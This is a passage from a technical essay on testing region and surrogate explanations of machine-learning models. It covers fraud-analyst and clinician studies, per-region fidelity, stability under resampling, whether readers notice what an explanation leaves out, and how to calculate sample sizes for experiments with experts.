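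|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79 |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51 |
| With TreeSHAP (Shapley values) | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 66 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 58 |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56 |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62 |

The score made the analysts faster and more accurate but did not significantly reduce the revenue lost. Most of the gain in accuracy came from blocking fewer genuine orders, a mistake that costs less than approving a fraudulent one. About 22 of the 28 seconds saved came from passing fewer orders to a senior colleague, since the times include ten minutes for each order passed on.

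None of the real explanations improved decisions compared with the score alone, and they did no better than random features. On average, the real explanations made the analysts slower. The order of the conditions is unlikely to have caused this, because practice should have made the analysts faster over time. Some analysts, though, checked the explanations more carefully than they might have at work, which could account for part of the delay.

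However, the explanations made the analysts more confident. They said they were sure of their decision for 24 percent of orders with the score alone and 36 percent with LIME, the condition in which they lost the most revenue. They were less confident with random and irrelevant features, so they could tell that something was wrong with those explanations, but their decisions were no worse.

The study was too small to rule out a small benefit. About 15 percent of the orders were fraudulent, so each condition contained only about 75 frauds. Only three analysts took part, so the results are also weak evidence of how others would respond. But the results show no sign of a benefit, and any benefit would have to outweigh the extra time.

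Small changes in an experiment's design can reverse such a conclusion. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Belém and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier experiment with the same analysts and the same three methods, in which explanations improved accuracy. Half of the orders in that experiment were fraudulent, far more than the analysts would see at work, and the researchers counted every mistake equally, whatever its cost.

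In interviews, the analysts asked how accurate the explanations had been on earlier orders and whether the listed features matched the reasons behind their team's past decisions. A region explanation might provide this information. For instance, a developer could show them how often high scores had been right for new customers with a foreign delivery address.

Such figures would have to come from the orders that analysts review. The company's system automatically approves about 82 percent of orders and rejects about 3 percent, so analysts mainly see cases where the model is uncertain. A region's accuracy across all orders would mostly reflect easy cases and could make the model look much more reliable than it is on the orders analysts review.

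### Evidence from doctors

Researchers can recruit larger numbers of doctors. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) compares the accuracy of 227 radiologists with and without AI predictions on 324 patient cases, using the average judgement of five expert radiologists as the standard. It studies the effect of the predictions, not of region explanations.

Some studies with doctors compare an AI and its explanations with no AI at all. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise a well-known 2018 study for making this comparison. In it, five anaesthetists were better at anticipating low blood oxygen during surgery when they had a model's risk estimates and Shapley values. No group saw the risk estimates without the explanations, so the estimates alone may have produced the improvement.

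In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), a study of breast-cancer diagnosis, clinicians were more accurate with the AI than without it in every condition. But in two of the later conditions, which added explanations, their accuracy was about 7 percentage points lower than in the first condition with AI. A comparison with unaided clinicians alone would have made these explanations look helpful. They were not region explanations, but a region explanation could also lower accuracy by giving users more to read without adding anything useful.

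*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) tested radiologists and other clinicians with AI predictions shown alone, with saliency maps (which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the model), and with similar examples retrieved for comparison. The radiologists relied less on the AI than the other clinicians did, and its mistakes misled them less often. Results from crowd workers may therefore not apply to specialists, who might already notice the errors that a warning describes.

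The clinicians in that study were also less accurate on the images the AI got wrong, even when they did not see its prediction. Those images were probably harder for everyone. If a model's weak regions are mostly cases that doctors also find difficult, a doctor who is warned about them may rightly distrust the model but still not make a better diagnosis. There, the doctor may need another test or a second opinion more than an explanation of the model.

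## Checking an explanation and testing it with experts

Experts' time is expensive, and an experiment with doctors or fraud analysts reveals little if the explanation they see misdescribes the model. A developer or auditor should first check that the explanation matches the model in every region and that slightly different data produce the same regions. They should then check that readers notice what the explanation leaves out, and only after that test whether experts make better decisions with it.

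### Measuring fidelity in every region

To check an explanation, the developer first runs it and the model on held-out cases, which were not used to choose the regions or rules, and counts how often their outputs match in each region. These cases can be unlabelled.

Suppose an explanation of a lending model matches the model on 920 of 1,000 held-out applicants. One of the explanation's regions, applicants over 60 who rent their homes, contains 100 of the 1,000.

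| | Applicants | Matches | Fidelity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 60 and renting | 100 | 60 | 60% | 50–69% |
| Everyone else | 900 | 860 | 96% | 94–97% |
| All | 1,000 | 920 | 92% | 90–94% |

The confidence interval is the range of true fidelities that fit the sample reasonably well. It is calculated here with Wilson's method, which also works for small samples. By this interval, the explanation is wrong about roughly three in ten applicants in the weak region at best, and no better than a coin toss at worst.

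The case count matters as much as the percentage. With 6 matches out of 10, the fidelity would also be 60 percent, but the interval would run from 31 to 83 percent. Estimating a fidelity of 60 percent to within 5 points takes about 370 cases. If the explanation has several regions, one may rank lowest partly by chance, so a developer with five regions should use 99 percent intervals. For the weak region above, that interval is 47 to 72 percent.

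The overall figure is an average weighted by the number of cases, so it hides the weak region. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) measured the same effect in surrogates for single predictions. Burger trained a small neural network on artificial data and picked 50 points where its probabilities for two classes were almost equal. Around each point, Burger fitted a simple model to 3,000 cases and tested it on 4,500 new ones. The average squared difference between the two models' probabilities was 0.054 over all test cases, but 0.109 close to the chosen point, where only 4 percent of the test cases lay. Points on the boundary between classes are probably harder to explain than most, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere.

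Burger also compares each surrogate with a constant guess. Its Target-Model Skill score divides the surrogate's disagreement with the model by the guess's disagreement and subtracts the result from 1. If the lending model approves 60 of the 100 applicants in the weak region, guessing that it approves everyone there is wrong for 40 of them. The surrogate also disagrees with the model on 40, so its skill in that region is 1 − 40/40, or zero. If the model approves 700 of all 1,000 applicants, the same guess is wrong for 300 and the surrogate for 80, so the overall skill is 1 − 80/300, or 0.73.

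An explanation can also fit badly for groups that its regions do not mention. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured fidelity by sex or race in four datasets. The largest gaps were for a neural network that predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam. The fidelity of two whole-model surrogates was 11.5 and 13.5 points below average for the racial group they fitted worst, and LIME's was 21.4 points below. In the other three datasets, the whole-model surrogates were never more than 1.5 points below average. The group with the worst fit was not always the smallest, so an auditor has to measure fidelity for every group.

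The direction of the mismatches matters too. If the model rejects all 40 mismatched applicants and the explanation approves them, the explanation overstates the region's approval rate by 40 points. If 20 mismatches go each way, the explanation gets the approval rate right, although fidelity is still 60 percent. More generally, Balagopalan and colleagues prove that an explanation misstates the gap in approval rates between two groups by the difference between the groups' average errors, where errors in opposite directions cancel.

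A surrogate with high fidelity to a model can still predict real outcomes poorly. Suppose the lending model correctly predicts repayment for 900 of the 1,000 applicants, and a simple scoring formula does so for 850. The explanation differs from the model on 80 applicants. If the model is right about all 80, the explanation is right about only 820 applicants in total, 30 fewer than the formula. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found real cases in which surrogates with high fidelity to a neural network predicted worse than linear models trained directly on the data.

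A developer who has too few real cases can generate more, but many of the generated ones may be impossible. When Burger added random noise to five features of census records, 73 percent of the new records broke a physical limit, mostly because they had negative capital gains or losses. Many people have zero for both, and noise makes each value negative half the time, so three quarters of the records generated from them have at least one impossible value. Drawing from similar real records avoided the problem.

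### Refitting on resampled data

The second check is whether the developer gets the same regions and rules after rebuilding the explanation for the same model. A second run on identical data is a good first test, because some methods make random choices. *SIRUS* (2019) reports that two rule-learning methods, RuleFit and Node harvest, gave quite different rules each time they ran on the same data.

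The developer can then draw a random sample of the original cases with replacement (a bootstrap sample), build a new explanation from it, and repeat this 100 times. A region that appears in 95 of the 100 explanations depends little on which cases were drawn. If a region appears in only 30, it is probably one of several that fit about equally well, and an auditor should not base a finding on it.

Liu and Mazumder (2025), in *MOSS*, measure the overlap between two explanations using the Dice–Sørensen coefficient, which is twice the number of shared rules divided by the sum of their rule counts. If one explanation has 10 rules, another has 8, and they share 6, the coefficient is 12/18, or 0.67. The developer averages the coefficient over all pairs of explanations. The formula printed in the paper mistakenly multiplies by the number of pairs instead of dividing.

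Liu and Mazumder give an example with nine rules learned from each of five versions of a dataset. With RuleFit, the rules explained 85 percent of the variation in the outcome, but no rule appeared all five times. With SIRUS, two rules appeared every time, but the rules explained only 74 percent. With their own method, MOSS, four rules appeared every time and the rules explained 83 percent, so it was more stable than RuleFit and almost as accurate. These rules predict outcomes, but surrogates, which imitate a model, may well face a similar trade-off between stability and accuracy.

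Published rankings of methods are a poor substitute for this test because they evidently depend on the data and settings. *SR4-Fit* (2026) ranks RuleFit among the most stable methods on six other datasets, which conflicts with the two earlier papers.

Counting identical rules can also be too strict. If one explanation uses "age is at least 50" and the next uses "age is at least 51", they share no rule, although they describe nearly the same people. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) compares how two explanations divide the same cases. It uses the Rand index, which is the share of all pairs of cases that both explanations put in the same region or both put in different regions. If moving the cutoff from 50 to 51 shifts 20 of 1,000 cases to the other region, the index is 96 percent.

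The Rand index needs a baseline because unrelated divisions also agree on many pairs. Two unrelated divisions agree on about 68 percent of pairs when each has five equal regions, and on 50 percent when each has two equal regions. This difference is one reason to compare only explanations with the same number of regions, as Herbinger and colleagues do.

A developer can't infer stability from fidelity. In another of Burger's experiments, on 250 predictions of a model trained on census data, shuffling the features in the sample changed the top-ranked feature in 16 to 20 percent of cases. Drawing a second sample in the same way as the first changed it in 8 percent. Yet the surrogates' average disagreement with the model on held-out cases stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066.

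If the explanation is unstable, the developer can often fix it by using the black-box model to label more cases. *Approximation Trees* (Zhou, Zhou and Hooker, 2018) does this for surrogates that divide the data with a series of cuts. It generates cases that resemble the real ones, labels them with the model, and estimates how likely a second batch would be to lead to a different cut. If that is too likely, it generates more cases.

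Suppose the chance is 21 percent with 1,000 cases, and the developer wants 5 percent. These probabilities correspond to 0.80 and 1.645 standard deviations on the normal curve, and the number of cases must be multiplied by the square of their ratio, which gives about 4,200. When two cuts are almost equally good, the required number of cases becomes very large, so Zhou and colleagues stop at a set maximum. A developer who reaches that maximum should tell readers that another cut would have done about as well.

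A stable explanation can still be wrong. A surrogate may omit race in all 100 refits even if the model uses it, so an auditor still has to query the model. Bootstrap samples come from the same population as the original data, so refitting on them doesn't test whether the explanation holds for a different population. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) describes a way to train explanations that are more reliable when the population changes, but a hospital that starts to admit different patients should still repeat both checks.

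### Checking that readers know what is missing

The third check is whether readers realise what an explanation leaves out. A doctor who reads the rule "smokers over 50 are high risk" cannot tell from it how the model rates anyone else, whether a patient's score would fall after quitting smoking, or whether the model is right.

Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested 200 crowd workers in the United Kingdom, 79 percent of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. The workers saw four kinds of explanation of simple models that predict the risk of a disease. For each one, they judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to determine whether one statement was true, but not the other. All the explanations described their models exactly, so poor fidelity could not have caused the workers' mistakes.

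When the explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, workers were right 85 percent of the time with a plot of how two features change the prediction, 68 percent with a chart of feature importance, 53 percent with a counterfactual and 50 percent with the model itself. When it did not, they did best with counterfactuals, at only 39 percent. On average, they chose "cannot infer" for about two of the eight statements, although it was the right answer for four.

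Asking readers how sure they feel would not reveal the problem, because for feature importance and the model itself, workers who read too much into the explanation were significantly more confident than those who recognised its limits. The researchers also conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are more misleading. This is less certain, because each kind of explanation was tested with different statements, and some may have been trickier than others.

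Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, tested a remedy. They analysed answers from 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI, about a neural network that scores applications for a higher credit limit. Half saw feature importance scores for a single applicant, and half saw ICE curves, which show how the applicant's score would change with each feature. Within each half, the researchers randomly assigned people to three conditions:

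1. The first group saw the explanation with a short note on what it shows.
2. The second group could also question a chatbot. If the explanation could not answer a question, the chatbot said so and gave the reason.
3. The third group used a chatbot that did the same and then supplied another explanation that did answer the question.

People in the chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. The correct answer to six of the ten was "cannot tell from this explanation". These are the shares of those six that people got right:

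| | Feature importance | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that states the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also gives another explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Stating the limits helped considerably, but people still missed half of these questions with feature importance and about two thirds with ICE curves. Adding a suitable second explanation brought a further significant improvement, though they still missed more than a third.

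Accuracy in the chatbot groups also rose on the questions that feature importance could answer, from 68 percent to about 80 percent, so people had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell" every time. However, they spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 minutes for the group without a chatbot, and some of the improvement may come from the extra practice.

The experiment had no group that received a second explanation without a statement of the limits. In earlier interviews with nine people, Xuan and colleagues found that extra explanations alone did not reliably correct misreadings. All nine had tried to judge a feature's importance from the shape of its ICE curve, which does not show importance. Some then treated a second explanation as confirmation. The experiment also does not show whether a printed list of limits would work as well as a chatbot that responds to a person's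 question.

Neither study tested region explanations or recruited experts, but a developer can easily adapt their method by writing ten questions about an explanation, making several of them unanswerable, and scoring the answerable and unanswerable questions separately. Separate scores matter because someone who answered "cannot tell" to every question in the 2026 study would have scored 60 percent overall, higher than the group that saw only feature importance, which scored about 44 percent.

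### Designing a test of experts' decisions

An explanation that passes these checks may still not help anyone. To find out, the developer needs cases with known correct answers from the experts' real work. Such cases can be unrepresentative. For example, a lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it approved the loan, so a test built on past loans omits everyone it rejected. A panel of senior specialists can supply answers for the missing cases, although they may be wrong.

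The developer then randomly assigns experts to two groups. Both see the case and the model's output, but only one sees the region explanation, so any difference between the groups comes from that explanation. A third group, given a meaningless explanation of similar length, would show whether the content matters or whether people just take more care when they have something extra to read.

The test cases must include some that the model gets wrong, in about the same proportion as in the experts' everyday work. The invented figures below show why, using an explanation that makes experts follow a yes-or-no model more often, whether the model is right or wrong.

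| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the model when it is right | 80% | 90% |
| Follow the model when it is wrong | 60% | 80% |
| Correct decisions if the model is right in 80% of cases | 72% | 76% |
| Correct decisions if the model is right in 60% of cases | 64% | 62% |

The same change in behaviour improves decisions with the better model and harms them with the worse one. If every output in the test were correct, the explanation would appear to raise accuracy by 10 points. The developer should therefore report results separately for right and wrong outputs. The developer can also include extra wrong outputs to measure their effect more precisely, as long as they weight the overall result back to the real proportion of wrong outputs.

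The main outcome should be the share of correct decisions, or the total harm from mistakes if some are much worse than others. Trust, confidence and speed are worth recording, but they can't show that decisions improved.

### Calculating the most an explanation could add

Before recruiting anyone, the developer can work out whether there is enough room for improvement to justify the experiment. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose using decision theory to compare real people with an ideal decision maker who knows exactly how often each outcome occurs for each kind of case and always chooses the best action.

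Suppose 220 of 1,000 patients have a disease. Without any records, the ideal decision maker would call everyone healthy and be right about 780 of them. Suppose an explanation then picks out a region of 200 patients, of whom 140 are ill. Calling everyone in that region ill and everyone else healthy would be right for 140 + 720 = 860 patients. Suppose the best possible result with the full records is 900 correct calls.

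| What the ideal decision maker sees | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the patient | 78% |
| Whether the patient is in the region | 86% |
| The patient's full record | 90% |

Guo and colleagues call the difference between the first and last rows, here 12 points, the theoretic value of explanation. It is the same for every explanation because it depends only on the decision and the available data. They prove that an explanation computed from the record and the model's output gives the ideal decision maker no new information, so its value must come from helping real people make better use of the information they already have.

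The next step is to measure how well doctors do with the model's output but no explanation. If they are right about 87 percent of patients, no explanation can add more than 3 points, and an experiment designed to detect a rise of 10 points would waste their time. Guo and colleagues use a stricter measure, which is how well an ideal decision maker would do if shown only the doctors' decisions. For instance, if doctors who say "ill" are usually wrong, the ideal decision maker would reverse that answer. This measure requires a small pilot study, whereas the 12-point limit requires only past records.

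In the medical example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, an unnecessary one scores 0, and no biopsy scores 0.5. Better use of the patient's data could add at most about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score without any data, so there was some room for explanations to help.

They also applied the method to two published experiments. In the first, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and highlighting the words that influenced the model raised their accuracy by 10 points. People without explanations had done little better than they would have by always giving the same answer, so they had a lot of room to improve. However, highlighting random words raised accuracy by 7 points, and the confidence intervals for the two results overlap widely. Much of the benefit may therefore not have come from the content of the explanations.

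In the second experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected, and their measured effects ranged from −2 to +1 points. Guo and colleagues write that their method would have predicted this failure. That is plausible, but they already knew the results, and two experiments are a small test.

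The accuracy of the limit depends on the data used to calculate it. In a set of medical scans, every image is unique, so an ideal decision maker who had memorised the answers would appear perfect. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases and checking the result on new data, but the limit then depends on the grouping. Doctors may also know things that are not in the records, such as how ill a patient looks, and could exceed a limit calculated without that information. The developer can test for this by checking whether adding the doctors' decisions to the records improves the ideal decision maker's score.

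### How many experts to recruit

If there is enough room for improvement, the developer has to decide what size of benefit the experiment should be able to detect. Suppose experts make 70 percent of decisions correctly without the explanation, and a rise to 80 percent would be worth having. With the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise of that size, the number of independent judgements needed in each group is

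n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.75 × 0.25) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2)]² / 0.1² ≈ 293

The 0.75 is the average of the two accuracies, and the 0.1 is the difference between them.

Judgements by the same expert are not independent, because some experts are better than others. If each expert judges 20 cases and the correlation between one person's judgements is 0.1, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1, or 2.9. That makes about 850 judgements per group, which takes 43 experts. Other choices give different numbers:

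| Plan | Experts per group |
|---|---|
| 20 cases each, correlation 0.1, rise from 70% to 80% | 43 |
| The same, with 10 cases each | 56 |
| The same, with 100 cases each | 32 |
| The same, with a correlation of 0.2 | 71 |
| The same, with a rise from 70% to only 75% | 182 |

Asking each expert to judge more cases soon stops helping. With a correlation of 0.1, a study would need 30 experts per group even if each judged an unlimited number of cases. The number of experts needed depends far more on the size of the benefit, and assuming a benefit of 10 points is optimistic. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of AI-assisted decisions in which explanations did not significantly improve decision quality.

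An experiment of this size also provides little evidence about the cases the model gets wrong. If the model errs on 4 of each expert's 20 cases, a group of 43 experts judges only 172 wrong outputs. With that many judgements in each group, the experiment can't reliably detect a change smaller than about 17 percentage points in how often experts override wrong outputs.

The calculation allows for differences between experts but not between cases. If all the experts judge the same 20 patients, the result may depend on those patients, so it is better to draw the cases from a larger pool and use each case in both groups.

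Few developers can recruit 86 radiologists. Fewer experts are needed if each one judges half of the cases with the explanation and half without it, because differences in skill then largely cancel out. If the explanation helps everyone about equally, 27 experts in total would be enough. However, experts may remember what they learned from the explanation when they judge cases without it, which would make its benefit look smaller. Having everyone do the unaided cases first avoids this but mixes the effect of the explanation with that of practice. For an explanation with only a few short rules, which experts could easily memorise, two separate groups are safer.
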